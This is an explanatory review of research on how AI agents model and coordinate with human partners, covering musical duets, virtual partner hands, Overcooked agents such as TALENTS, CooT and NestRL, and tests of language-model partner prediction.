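Partners in live duets matched each other's activity more closely than in recorded duets, so when one played many notes, the other tended to as well. They were also slightly better synchronised. For notes that the two pianists played within 100 milliseconds of each other, the distributions of timing gaps differed by at most 2.4 percentage points between live and recorded duets. This difference was statistically significant because there were so many notes.

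To study harmony, Setzler and Goldstone used a measure of consonance, which is how stable a group of notes sounds. They subtracted the average consonance of the two pianists' separate parts from the consonance of the parts together:

emergent consonance = consonance together − average consonance apart

A C major chord scores 0.65 for consonance on its own. If one pianist plays C major while the other plays F major, the combination scores 0.49, so the emergent consonance is −0.16. If the other plays F sharp major instead, the two chords clash, although each sounds fine alone. The combination scores 0.13, so the emergent consonance is −0.52.

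Emergent consonance was only about 0.01 higher in live duets than in duets with a recording, and the difference in overall consonance was not statistically clear. More consonance is not always better, since jazz musicians often want some tension. The measure is more useful for showing who responded to whom. In live duets, both pianists harmonised with what their partner had just played, while in duets with a recording only the live pianist could do this.

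Setzler and Goldstone attribute the advantage of live duets to mutual adaptation. But each recording came from a duet with somebody else. The recorded pianist might have left a gap for her original partner to fill, or changed key in response to something he played. The new pianist could not hear that partner, so a recording may be harder to play with than an unresponsive musician who plays a good solo. Comparing the two would show how much of the difficulty comes from the lack of a response and how much from responses to a partner the new pianist can't hear.

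### A virtual hand that pulls the other way

Kelso, de Guzman and colleagues (2009), in *Virtual Partner Interaction (VPI)*, had people move an index finger while watching an animated hand do the same. The hand ran on a model of rhythmic movement that Haken, Kelso and Bunz published in 1985. Its central quantity is the relative phase, φ, which is how far apart two moving fingers are in their cycles. In the model, it changes as follows:

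dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The positive constants a and b describe how strongly the movements influence each other. Two patterns can be stable. In the in-phase pattern, φ is 0 and both fingers bend together. In the anti-phase pattern, φ is π, or half a cycle, and one finger bends while the other straightens.

A small disturbance, δ, shows when each pattern is stable:

near in-phase: dδ/dt = −(a + 4b)δ

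near anti-phase: dδ/dt = (a − 4b)δ

Disturbances to in-phase movement always shrink, so the fingers return to moving together, but disturbances to anti-phase movement shrink only if 4b is greater than a. As people move faster, b becomes smaller relative to a, so above a critical speed only the in-phase pattern remains stable.

Kelso and colleagues told ten people to move in phase with the virtual hand. They had reversed the sign of the hand's response to the person, so its equation pulled it towards anti-phase. For comparison, they included trials in which the hand ignored the person and moved like a metronome. They classified each trial by how well the person stayed in phase:

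| Virtual hand | Speed | Stable | Switched in and out of phase | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the person | Slower | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Responded in the opposite direction | Slower | 42.5% | 37.5% | 20% |
| Ignored the person | Faster | 2.5% | 42.5% | 55% |
| Responded in the opposite direction | Faster | 2.5% | 32.5% | 65% |

At the slower speed, the opposing hand was clearly harder to work with. At the faster speed, people had trouble even when the hand did not respond to them, so its opposing pull contributed little to most of the failures.

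The opposing hand also created a problem that Kelso and colleagues had seen in simulations. When the person stayed in phase for a long time, the hand's movements shrank until they were hard to see. Some people switched briefly to anti-phase, which made the hand move more, then followed the instructions again. Others made smaller movements or bent their finger further throughout. Simulations confirmed that these two changes could keep the hand moving.

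Nobody had told the participants about these solutions, and Kelso and colleagues saw no sign that the participants had planned them. Some participants said the machine was "messing" with them. Yet the program used only the current position and speed of the person's finger. It made no predictions and had no information about what the person was trying to do. A partner model at the very bottom of the scale can therefore give people the impression that their partner has intentions.

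### A virtual player with its own style

The virtual hand's contribution was a simple rhythm. Zhai and colleagues wanted a virtual player for the mirror game that could also move in the style of a particular person. They measured style by how often a person moves at each speed when playing alone. Their program repeatedly chooses the movement that minimises a cost:

J = ½θₚ(x − r)² + ½∫[θₛ(ẋ − s)² + ηu²]dt

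The first term penalises the distance between the virtual player's position, x, and the person's predicted position, r, at the end of a short interval. The second penalises the difference between the virtual player's velocity, ẋ, and a recorded velocity, s, which supplies the style. The last term, in which η is a small constant, penalises the use of too much force, u. The weights θₚ and θₛ add up to 1, so giving more weight to following the person leaves less for matching the recorded style.

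The program uses basic extrapolation, predicting that the person will keep up her latest speed for the next 0.03 seconds. It doesn't need to predict further ahead because it will soon make another choice.

The same program could follow or lead, depending on the weights the researchers chose. With θₚ at 0.9, the virtual player followed, typically staying about 3.4 centimetres from the person and moving at speeds closer to hers than to the recorded style. With θₚ at 0.1, it led. The typical distance rose to about 4.8 centimetres, and its speeds matched the recorded style more closely.

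In a separate test, five people and several virtual players tracked the same recorded movement. Zhai and colleagues' program was the most human-like virtual player overall, though it lagged by about 0.13 seconds, while people lagged by about 0.20 seconds. They also tested the original mirror game's model, which combines reaction and prediction. It wobbled around a human leader's position even when the leader was still, as expected from a reactive part that keeps overshooting.

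These tests show that the program can follow and lead, but not that it can improvise. When it leads, its contribution comes from a recording somebody made earlier. The weights determine how closely it keeps to this recording, but nothing the person does can make it generate new ideas.

Setting both weights to 0.5 would not necessarily help, because the program would compromise between following the person and keeping its own style. Hart and colleagues found that people in co-confident motion instead both switched to a third, smoother way of moving. A program might get closer to this by changing its style during the game, for example by using smoother strokes once the person seemed ready to join in. *Design of a Virtual Player for Joint Improvisation with Humans in the Mirror Game* covers the version without a leader, in which players are told to imitate each other, create interesting movements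 and enjoy playing.

### Choosing notes before hearing them

A program that accompanies an improvising musician has to produce new material quickly enough to stay in time. Suppose a singer improvises at 120 beats per minute, or 500 milliseconds per beat, and the program takes 200 milliseconds to choose a chord and play it. If it waits to hear what she sings on the beat, its chord will be 200 milliseconds late. To be on time, it has to choose the chord while she is still singing the previous note.

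The program can hide this delay by committing to notes ahead of time. For example, it could plan chords for the next four beats but commit only to the first. As the singer continues, it would keep the planned chords that still fit and replace the rest. Committing further ahead makes the program less likely to miss a beat if a calculation takes too long, but it must then predict more of the melody and has less chance to revise the chords.

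Sometimes the program will guess wrong. If it has committed to F sharp major and the singer outlines a C major chord, the two will clash badly. The program can't undo the clash, but it can cut the chord short or choose the next one so that the clash sounds like deliberate tension.

The singer may also solve the problem by changing her melody to suit the chord. This is plausible, since the pianists who played with recordings harmonised with notes their partner could not change. But if she has to repair every wrong guess the program makes, the program is effectively leading, even if its designers meant it to follow. Showing her the planned chords would let her choose whether to go along with them, but she would have to read while singing.

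A program improvising with a singer can make fewer wrong guesses by playing less. It could hold a single low note that fits most melodies, or wait and echo what she has just sung. She would rarely hear a clash, but would have to come up with nearly all the musical ideas herself.

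## Which facts about a partner does an AI need to know?

An AI needs to know a fact about its partner only if that fact changes what the AI should do. For example, a program accompanying a singer doesn't need to know which of two melodies she will choose if it is about to hold a low note that fits both. It does need to know before playing a chord that fits only one of them.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, made this idea precise. In their example, a driver needs to know which side of the road other people drive on and that they will stop at red lights, but not where they are going or whether their cars are manual or automatic.

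### Partners who call for the same response

A policy is a complete rule for how a player acts in every situation that could arise. A best response is a policy that gives the highest joint payoff against a given partner, and there may be several. Two partners are strategically equivalent if the same responses are best against both. If BR(p) is the set of best responses to a partner who follows policy p, then:

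p ~ q if and only if BR(p) = BR(q)

This sorts all possible partners into classes. The same responses are best with every partner in a class, so an AI loses nothing by confusing two of them. If it confuses partners from different classes, it can't be sure which responses are best, because some response is best with one partner but not the other. To choose the best response, the AI therefore needs to know only which class its partner is in.

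Lauffer and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. Player X chooses A or B, player Y chooses C, D or E at the same time, and both receive the same payoff:

| | Y plays C | Y plays D | Y plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| X plays A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X plays B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose Y plays D with probability d. Then:

expected payoff of A = 1 − d

expected payoff of B = d

A is better if Y plays D less than half the time, B is better if she plays it more than half the time, and they are equally good if she plays it exactly half the time. X can therefore place Y in one of the three classes without knowing how she divides her other choices between C and E. A partner who always plays C is strategically equivalent to one who always plays E, and also to one who plays D 40 percent of the time, because A is X's better choice against all three, even though it earns only 0.6 on average against the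 last one instead of 1.

X needs to know slightly less about its partner if it has to find only one best response, not all of them. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) defines the smallest set of policies that contains a best response to every possible teammate. In this game the set is just A and B, so X can treat a partner who plays D exactly half the time as belonging to either of the other classes. The difference is larger in a game where two players score only if they pick the same action out of ten. That game has 1,023 classes of partner, one for each set of actions that could tie for best, but ten responses cover them all.

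A fact that is irrelevant in this sense can still be useful as a clue. Suppose X has never met Y but knows that people from Y's club usually play D. Before the first round, Y's club may be the best evidence X has about what Y will play. Once X knows how often Y herself plays D, the club makes no difference.

### What cooks need to know in Overcooked

Lauffer and colleagues applied their analysis to several small Overcooked kitchens:

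| Task | Can the cooks see each other? | Classes of partner | What distinguishes the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an onion exactly one step after a tomato | Yes | 2 | Who fetches which vegetable |
| Deliver two onions using one well-placed square | Yes | 2 | Who takes the square first |
| Deliver two onions in a cramped kitchen | Yes | 2 | Who collects onions first |
| Put an onion and a tomato in the same pot, walking around a central island | Yes | 1 | Nothing |
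| Add an onion exactly one step after a tomato | No | 6 | Who fetches which vegetable, and whether the tomato goes in at step 4, 5 or 6 |

In the kitchen with the central island, an AI cook needs no advance knowledge of its partner, even though the cooks could walk around the island in different ways, use different pots and fetch different vegetables. It does have to watch her, because the best policy includes going around the other way when she is coming towards it.

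Advance knowledge matters when both cooks must choose at the same moment between plans that are equally good but don't fit together. This is rare when they can see each other, since one can wait for the other to commit. When the pot blocks their view, neither can do this, and the number of classes rises from two to six.

These counts apply to very short episodes, which lasted 7 to 11 steps in the kitchens where the cooks could see each other. Lauffer and colleagues also left out partners who play badly. In most kitchens, they considered only pairs of policies in which neither cook could do better by changing their own policy alone. A single class therefore means that an AI needs no advance knowledge of a competent partner, but it may not cope with one who plays badly.

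Experiments with trained agents support the idea that Overcooked requires little knowledge of a partner. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained agents with copies of themselves and then paired them with strangers, which were agents from other training runs. In one kitchen, the average score fell from 163 with a copy to 59 with a stranger. When agents practised from a wider range of starting situations, still only with copies of themselves, the scores rose to 184 with a copy and 140 with a stranger. Much of the earlier drop had occurred because strangers led the agents into situations they had never seen.

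However, in a kitchen called Coordination Ring, the same training reduced the gap only from 118 points to 71. Lauffer and colleagues found a single class in a kitchen of the same name, though their task was much shorter. The theory describes an agent that has already found the best policy, including what to do whichever way its partner walks. A trained network may not have found that policy, and can then fail with a stranger even if it didn't need to know anything about her beforehand.

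### When the partner is still learning

The analysis assumes that the AI knows the payoff, that its partner's policy is fixed, and that the AI chooses the best possible response. All three assumptions are doubtful when the partner is a person who is still learning.

Suppose the AI's payoff is the number of soups served, and its partner is slow at preparing ingredients. The AI's best response may be to do all the preparation itself. That helps a partner who only wants a high score, but not one who is playing to get better at preparing ingredients. The two partners belong to the same class because they act alike, yet they need different things from the AI. Lauffer and colleagues say that their theory also covers players with different payoffs, but each player must still know their own. An AI that is supposed to help someone can't fully know its own payoff without knowing what that person wants.

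Partners may also share a goal but have different information about it. In some of the new kitchens that Gessler and colleagues designed, only one cook can see which recipe earns points. In one such kitchen, agents trained with copies of themselves averaged 145 points with a copy and −81 with an unfamiliar partner, because each pair had developed its own signals.

More capable AI has since largely closed this gap between programs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write and test programs to play the game. In the same kitchen, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 points when paired with a copy and 172 when paired with a program from a separate run. The programs could settle on a signal during play by using the feedback after each delivery. They played only with other programs in these kitchens, so it is unclear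 how well a person still learning the game would pick up the signals.

A fixed policy can include some adaptation. For example, Y might always copy whatever worked in the previous round, and X could find the best response to that rule. But a learner may change the rule itself. Suppose Y plays D 30 percent of the time in her first session and 10 percentage points more often in each session after that. A is the best response in the first two sessions, the two actions are equally good in the third, and B is best from the fourth onwards. An AI that identified her class in the first session and never checked again would choose the wrong action from the fourth session onwards. When a partner's policy is changing, the AI needs to know how fast.

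She may also be learning from the AI, X. Suppose she currently plays D 60 percent of the time, so B is X's best response. If X keeps playing B, she will learn to play D every time. If X keeps playing A, she will learn to avoid D. Either way, they end up earning 1 in every round. The most important fact about her is then that she is learning, and X may do best by choosing one action and sticking to it, much as people make themselves predictable by being consistent. If X switches whenever her habits change, she has nothing stable to learn.

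Requiring X to play the exact best response can make small differences between partners look more important than they are. If Y plays D 51 percent of the time, B is the best response, but choosing A lowers X's payoff by only 0.02 per round. If Y plays D 90 percent of the time, choosing A lowers it by 0.8. If X accepts a payoff up to 10 percent below the best available, either action is acceptable whenever Y plays D between about 47 and 53 percent of the time.

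Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, showed how much this tolerance can reduce the number of models needed. They simulated a school bully who had to predict how a teacher would punish him. He started with 66 possible models of the teacher, which differed in how much she cared about each of three pupils. Merging models that predicted the same behaviour left four or five. Merging those that he could confuse without doing any worse left between two and four. They repeated this for 66 kinds of bully with different priorities. Seven kinds of bully needed only one model if they accepted a loss of up to 10 percent, so they had nothing to find out about the teacher. Another kind needed four models even when it accepted a loss of 25 percent.

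People don't respond exactly as a planner would either. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works out what its partner can do by comparing their behaviour with simulated plans. This helped considerably in a simulated household where some plans were clearly more efficient than others. A simulated person corrected about 75 percent of the agent's actions at first. After several tasks, this fell to below 30 percent for a person with few limitations and below 5 percent for one with many.

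In a version of Overcooked where many plans were about equally good, the agent learned to expect fewer impossible actions from its partner, but the partner still corrected it nearly as often. Knowing what the partner could do did not tell the agent which of several good plans the partner would choose.

Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 15 people playing Overcooked with a computer-controlled assistant. Their behaviour rarely matched the single plan that the agent simulated for each set of abilities. When the agent compared their behaviour with varied plans instead, the errors in its estimates fell by 40 to 50 percent. Considering varied plans matters even more with a beginner, who may choose a poor plan despite being able to carry out a better one. An agent that predicts that she will follow the best plan could mistake her inexperience for inability and stop giving her the chance to learn.

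### What a network learns about its partner

Lauffer and colleagues calculated which facts matter, but a neural network trained to do a task has no list of them. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, asked whether a network would learn useful facts about its partner anyway. They used recurrent networks, which update a memory at every step. They rewarded the networks only for serving soup and, early in training, for steps towards making it. Nothing in the design or the rewards encouraged a network to represent its partner.

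The partners were programs that differed in how often they could act on each of two subtasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup. The main network could assign its partner to either subtask at every step. The researchers tested it in five small kitchens, with partners whose combinations of speeds had not appeared in training. It scored higher than both a network without memory and a recurrent network trained with only one partner. It also tended to give its partners the subtask they were faster at.

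To find out what the networks remembered, Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. At the start of an episode, the probes read the partner's speeds no better than chance. They became more accurate as the episode went on, and were most accurate for the network that had trained with varied partners and could assign their subtasks. They were much less accurate for a network that had trained with varied partners but could not assign subtasks, and even less accurate than for the network trained with only one partner.

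This is roughly what we would expect from strategic equivalence. If the network can choose its partner's job, the best choice depends on which job the partner does faster. If it can't, it has fewer ways to use that information. When the researchers made the network itself faster, it had less need to model its partner and settled on a policy that did not depend on the partner's abilities. Which facts about a partner matter can therefore depend on what the AI itself can do.

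However, probes can detect information that a network doesn't use. They became more accurate over time even for the network trained with one partner, which had never needed to tell partners apart. A fast partner changes what happens in the kitchen, and a network's memory may retain some trace of this. The way the main network assigned subtasks is better evidence that it used what it had learned. The researchers trained each type of network five times per kitchen and kept the best one, so the results don't show how reliably partner models emerge.

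In another experiment, the researchers trained a network with partners whose speeds sometimes changed during an episode. They then tested it in three kitchens with a partner that was fast at one subtask and slow at the other, and reversed these speeds halfway through. After the change, soup production recovered and the network moved its partner mostly to the other subtask. Its memory also came to resemble its memory in episodes where the partner had the new speeds from the start. A person who is learning would be a harder test, because her abilities change gradually and depend partly on which jobs she gets to practise.

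Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained networks that could not see their partners and received only their own position, the direction they faced and what they held as input. The partners only prepared ingredients, with varying competence, so there was no subtask to assign. The network trained with varied partners served an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for the one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for the one without memory.

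A cook therefore has reason to learn about its partner's ability even if it can't assign jobs, because it can do more of the work itself when the partner is unreliable. But the soup counts are only indirect evidence that the network had a model of its partner. It may have recognised that its partner was unreliable, or it may have learned a routine that worked fairly well with everyone.

### How much of a partner model is enough?

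The task determines how much an AI needs to know about its partner. In the kitchen with the central island, the AI can start with no model of a competent partner and respond to what it sees. When it assigns jobs to partners who work at different speeds, it needs to know their abilities. When the pot hides the other cook, it needs to know her strategy, including when she will add her vegetable.

Another of Lauffer and colleagues' games requires knowledge near the top of the scale. One player sees a black or white square and sends a 0 or a 1 to the other, who has to guess the colour. The second player needs to know which code the first is using, because knowing the first player's goal and abilities doesn't help them decide what a 0 means. The first player also has to choose a code that the second will understand.

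More detail than the task requires is wasted and may do harm. When Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) made language-model agents predict their partner's next action in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, success fell in 15 of 16 comparisons. Even a relevant fact helps only if the agent acts on it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes a "belief-action gap", in which an agent correctly identifies what its teammate is doing but still duplicates the work or follows an outdated plan.

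An AI can also reason too deeply for its partner. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) calls an agent zeroth-order if it treats its partner as part of the environment. A first-order agent assumes that its partner is zeroth-order, a second-order agent assumes that its partner is first-order, and so on. An agent is therefore most likely to coordinate well with a partner one level above or below it.

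When two people meet in a narrow corridor, they pass easily if one keeps walking and the other expects this and steps aside. If each expects the other to keep walking, they may both step to the same side and still block each other. Thinking one step further helps only if the other person doesn't do the same, so an AI may need to know how much its partner is reasoning about the AI.

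## Do AI agents that model their partner coordinate better?

An agent that has practised with many different partners may work well with a new one even if it learns nothing about that partner. To show that partner models are useful, researchers therefore have to show that the models improve coordination beyond what varied practice achieves alone.

Early Overcooked agents learned by playing with copies of themselves. This works well in competitive games like Go, where an opponent's unexpected mistake usually helps the agent. In Overcooked, a partner's mistake hurts both players, and an agent trained only with copies of itself has no practice at coping with it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that such agents did poorly with people. Agents that practised with a model trained to imitate recorded human play did better.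 Recording people is expensive, so later researchers generated varied artificial partners instead. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) included half-trained agents to stand in for less skilled players.

The early failures are no longer a good guide to what AI can do. In some kitchens, Gessler and colleagues' wider practice and Chirra and colleagues' language models closed much of the gap between how well agents play with copies of themselves and how well they play with strangers. Varied practice is now the baseline for new methods to beat. Its weakness is that an agent may learn one way of playing that works tolerably with everybody. Newer methods try to learn about the partner during the game.

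### Working out a partner's strategy

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces an agent called TALENTS, which has a fixed set of strategy types and infers which one best describes its partner.

TALENTS learns the types from recorded games between other artificial agents. One neural network compresses a stretch of a player's behaviour into a short list of numbers, and a second uses these numbers and the current situation to predict the player's next few actions. Players who act alike get similar numbers, so a standard clustering program can group them into types. The second network can also imitate a player of any type, which gives TALENTS partners to practise with. TALENTS is given each partner's type during practice, so it learns how to respond to each one.

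With a new partner, TALENTS starts by giving every type the same weight. Each type then supplies a prediction of what the partner will do next. Once she has acted, the types that gave her action a high probability gain weight:

vᵢ = wᵢ × pᵢ^η / Σⱼ (wⱼ × pⱼ^η)

A second step moves all the weights slightly closer together:

new wᵢ = (1 − α) × vᵢ + α / K

Here wᵢ is the weight on type i before the action, pᵢ is the probability of the action under type i, and K is the number of types. The constant η sets how quickly the weights change, and α is the share of the weight that the agent spreads evenly over all types. TALENTS responds to whichever type has the most weight.

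The second step matters when the partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two types, one that prepares ingredients and one that serves soup. Each type assigns a probability of 0.8 to every action of a partner who fits it and 0.2 to every action of a partner who doesn't, and η is 1. If the partner prepares ingredients for 50 actions and then switches to serving, an agent without the second step needs about 50 more actions before it gives the serving type more weight. With the second step and α at 0.1, the serving type's weight never falls below 5 percent, and it becomes the larger of the two after two serving actions. The researchers tested this by replacing an artificial partner with a different one halfway through a game. A version of TALENTS without the second step did not detect the change and scored lower in the second half.

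The researchers compared TALENTS with two other agents. One practised with a varied population. The other, GAMMA, practised with imitations from the same kind of network but did not sort them into types. With 12 unfamiliar artificial partners, TALENTS had the highest average score in three of four kitchens. In the most open kitchen, for example, when the researchers used their most varied set of training agents, TALENTS scored 842, GAMMA scored 574 and the other agent scored 470.

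In the fourth kitchen, where the jobs are strictly divided between the two cooks, the agent with ordinary varied practice did best. The researchers suspect that TALENTS had practised with too many poor partners there and had rarely earned any points to learn from. With the jobs already fixed, there is also less to find out about the partner.

The researchers then recruited 119 people online, and each played a four-minute round with each of the three agents. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of the others. People also rated TALENTS as more fluent and trustworthy than the agent with ordinary varied practice, but the researchers report no significant advantage over GAMMA on these ratings.

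This is good evidence that TALENTS, which needed no recordings of people, is a better partner than the other two agents, but weaker evidence that tracking the person's strategy is the reason. TALENTS and GAMMA also practised differently, and the experiment that changed how TALENTS updates its weights used only artificial partners. Testing people with a version of TALENTS that never revised its first guess about their strategy would show how much the tracking contributes.

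### Learning from earlier rounds

TALENTS has to fit every partner into one of its types. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the agent a record of its recent games with the partner. The agent, called the Coordination Transformer (CooT), uses the same kind of neural network as a language model.

To train CooT, the researchers created 36 artificial partners with different habits by rewarding or penalising particular events. For example, one partner might earn points for standing still, while another might lose points for picking up dishes. For each partner, they trained a second agent to be its best response. CooT then received the records of five games played by one of these pairs, along with a separate situation from the kitchen, and had to predict what the best-response agent would do in it. Because the situation did not follow on from the recorded games, CooT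 could not just continue a familiar sequence and had to use the records to work out which response suited the partner.

CooT's record of a new partner starts empty. After each round, CooT adds that round to the record, which holds only the five most recent, but the network does not change. CooT therefore learns about a partner mainly between rounds, whereas TALENTS can revise its estimate of the partner after a single action.

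Wang and colleagues tested CooT with unfamiliar artificial partners in five kitchens. It averaged 69 points, compared with 56 for the next-best method, and earned 57 percent of what a best-response agent for each partner would have earned. They also tested an agent that learned to imitate the same best-response agents but lacked CooT's record of earlier rounds. CooT scored 102 to the imitator's 99 in a kitchen where the cooks mostly worked in separate areas, but 46 to 9 in a shared kitchen with several recipes. So the record seems to help mainly where the right action depends on the partner's habits.

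CooT improved over roughly the first 15 rounds with a partner. When Wang and colleagues swapped the partner for one with different habits, it recovered within six rounds. A longer record did not help. In one kitchen, CooT scored 41 with a record of five rounds and 36 with seven, perhaps because the oldest rounds no longer matched the partner's current behaviour. However, its scores in that kitchen typically varied by about 4 points between training runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

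In the human study, 36 people played eight rounds of about 40 seconds with each of four agents, without knowing which was which. MEP and HSP are agents trained with varied artificial partners.

| Agent | Average score | Rating for collaboration | Rating for adaptivity | People who liked it best | Negative comments | Comments that it adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 | 13 | 9 |
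| MEP | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Imitator | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 | 19 | 3 |
| HSP | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 | 21 | 5 |

CooT did best overall with people and HSP came last, though CooT's rating for adaptivity was only slightly higher than MEP's. With artificial partners in the same kitchen, HSP and MEP had scored 41 and 40, slightly more than CooT's 38. A method's success with artificial partners is therefore an unreliable guide to how well people will play with it, even in the same kitchen.

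Many participants complained that agents, including CooT, got in their way or failed to learn from them. One wrote that CooT blocked their path so often that they stood looking at each other for a long time. It also tended to fill one pot and then wait beside it with a plate while the other pot stood empty. Another participant thought CooT was good at the game but "refused to adapt to my strategy". The researchers left this comment out of their list of negative comments, so the counts in the table are only rough. Others did see CooT learn, including one who said it blocked them at first but improved.

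Eight rounds may not have been enough, since CooT took about 15 to adjust to artificial partners. A more basic problem is that those partners had fixed habits. A person whose path is blocked may start waiting, or walk around the kitchen the other way, and CooT never trained with partners that changed their habits in response to its actions.

### Practising with partners who adapt

In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents for this situation. They used a version of Overcooked in which two players can make any of three salads but cannot talk. Each salad needs one ingredient from each player's side of the kitchen, so the players must choose the same salad. If both adapt at once, each may switch to the salad the other has just abandoned.

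Two adaptive agents trained together tend to develop habits that don't work with other partners. Biswas and colleagues found that agents trained in pairs always succeeded with their own partner, but only 19 percent of the time with agents from other pairs. Agents from different pairs often failed together even when both had learned to make the same salad.

NestRL trains one side at a time. The researchers start with simple hand-written programs, called level 0, that each make one particular salad whatever their partner does. Level 1 agents practise with several of these programs, so they learn to find out which salad the partner is making and help with it. The researchers then freeze the level 1 agents and use them as practice partners for a level 2 agent, which must learn to work with a partner that adapts to it.

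Since only one partner is learning at any time, the two can't invent a private signal together. Biswas and colleagues prove that no such signals emerge, but the proof assumes that the hand-written programs contain none and that each new agent finds the best possible policy for its partners. A trained network may not find that policy.

They also gave five existing kinds of agent the same practice with adaptive partners. The table shows how often each agent succeeded with adaptive partners it had not practiced with.

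| Agent | After practice with fixed partners | After practice with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL's own design | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| LIAMx, a version of LIAM | 35% | 92% |

All six agents did better after practising with adaptive partners, but the improvement was significant for only four of them in a test that compared results partner by partner. Each row used different test partners, so comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within them.

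Still, the table suggests that an agent doesn't need an explicit partner model to adapt. LIAM is trained to predict what its partner sees and does. Generalist has no such training and uses what happened in earlier episodes, yet it succeeded at least as often. This fits Mon-Williams and colleagues' finding that networks can learn about their partners without being instructed to. Changing the practice partners raised success rates by 19 to 57 percentage points, more than most of the differences between designs.

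The agents also learned different roles. Level 1 agents usually waited until their partner had committed to a salad. Level 2 agents had practised with partners who wait, so they learned to commit first, and did so in about 80 percent of episodes. When they did, their partner joined them 84 percent of the time. Agents trained the usual way with existing methods committed first in only 23 to 46 percent of episodes, so both partners often ended up waiting or working on different salads.

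In a harder version, each partner could make only some of the salads. The level 2 agent learned to find out which ones by picking up an ingredient and waiting for a reaction. Partners who could use the ingredient picked up the matching one after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 steps for those who could not. When the first ingredient did not suit the partner, the agent switched to one that did in 61 percent of episodes. It succeeded in only 21 percent of the episodes in which it switched, and in none of those in which it didn't. Overall, it succeeded 77 percent of the time, while none of the existing methods, which had practised only with fixed partners, succeeded more than 41 percent of the time.

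Twenty-five people played ten episodes with the NestRL agent and ten with PACE, the strongest existing method under its usual training. They delivered a salad in 80 percent of episodes with NestRL and 52 percent with PACE. Success rose over each round of five episodes with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. People also felt less time pressure with NestRL and rated it more adaptive (4.4 versus 2.6).

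It may seem odd to call an agent that usually goes first the more adaptive partner. The agent may have adjusted to people, or people may have quickly learned to follow it and enjoyed the result. The delivery rates cannot distinguish these explanations, because either would make success rise over a round. The study shows that practice with adaptive partners can produce an agent that people work with more successfully, at least when it doesn't matter which salad they make, but not that the agent learned more about its partners.

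*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) describes an agent that selects a way of behaving instead of labelling its partner. One part of the agent chooses among five or six behaviours based on the game so far, and another carries out the choice. During training, the agent earns extra reward for keeping these behaviours distinct, so that it has a real choice when it meets a new partner. In effect, it needs to know only which response suits the partner, as in Lauffer and colleagues' theory of strategic equivalence.

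Twenty-four people each played with this agent and with an earlier one that had a similar two-part design but no reward for varied responses. Average scores were 30 to 75 percent higher with the new agent in all five kitchens. Ahmad and colleagues report only averages for the human study, not how much participants differed, so it's hard to tell how reliable the improvement is.

### Reasoning about a person who is reasoning about the AI

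NestRL's agent is trained to think one level deeper than its practice partners, but a real person may think more or less deeply than those partners do. Another experiment paired people with agents that reasoned one or two levels deep. In simulations, pairs did best when the partners' depths were complementary, as the corridor example in the last section suggests. The human data showed no such advantage, though fitting the agents more closely to each person recovered some of it.

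The simulations show what would help if people reasoned as the model assumes. The human results show that choosing the right depth of reasoning is not enough if the rest of the model describes the person badly. An agent may correctly infer that a person is trying to predict its actions, but be wrong about which actions she expects.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people benefit from working with an agent that reasons about them. The agent used a language model and worked with people in real time in a shared workspace. Giving it the ability to reason about its partner did not significantly change team performance, but people understood the agent better and felt that it understood them better. Teams performed worse when the person and the agent could both send messages, and most participants thought communicating added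 to their workload.

A partner model may therefore make a collaboration feel better without making it more productive, so participants' feeling of being understood is poor evidence that the model has improved the work. The better experience can still be worthwhile, particularly if people will work with the agent for a long time.

### Telling a language model to predict its partner

All the game-playing agents above trained for a long time with practice partners. A language model can take on a new task without such training, so a designer might instead instruct it to think about what its partner will do next. Szlatincsán and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated household tasks, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen.

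A robot and a simulated human, controlled by separate copies of the same language model, worked on each task together. They could not send each other messages or plans. Each knew the layout of the house but had to find the objects. Only the human could clean, fill, pour or switch things on and off, so some tasks needed both of them.

The researchers independently varied three things: whether agents could see what a partner in the same room was doing, such as walking or picking up an apple; whether agents could, when they met, exchange what they knew about the locations and condition of objects; and whether agents had to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own. They tested all eight combinations with four language models.

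The table shows the effects of seeing the partner and of having to predict, each introduced separately. Wasted effort is the share of actions that moved objects unnecessarily.

| Language model | Wasted effort, partner not visible | Wasted effort, partner visible | Success without prediction | Success with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3% | 58.5% | 60.9% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4% | 36.5% | 76.0% | 72.9% |
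| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.3% | 33.0% | 80.4% | 76.0% |
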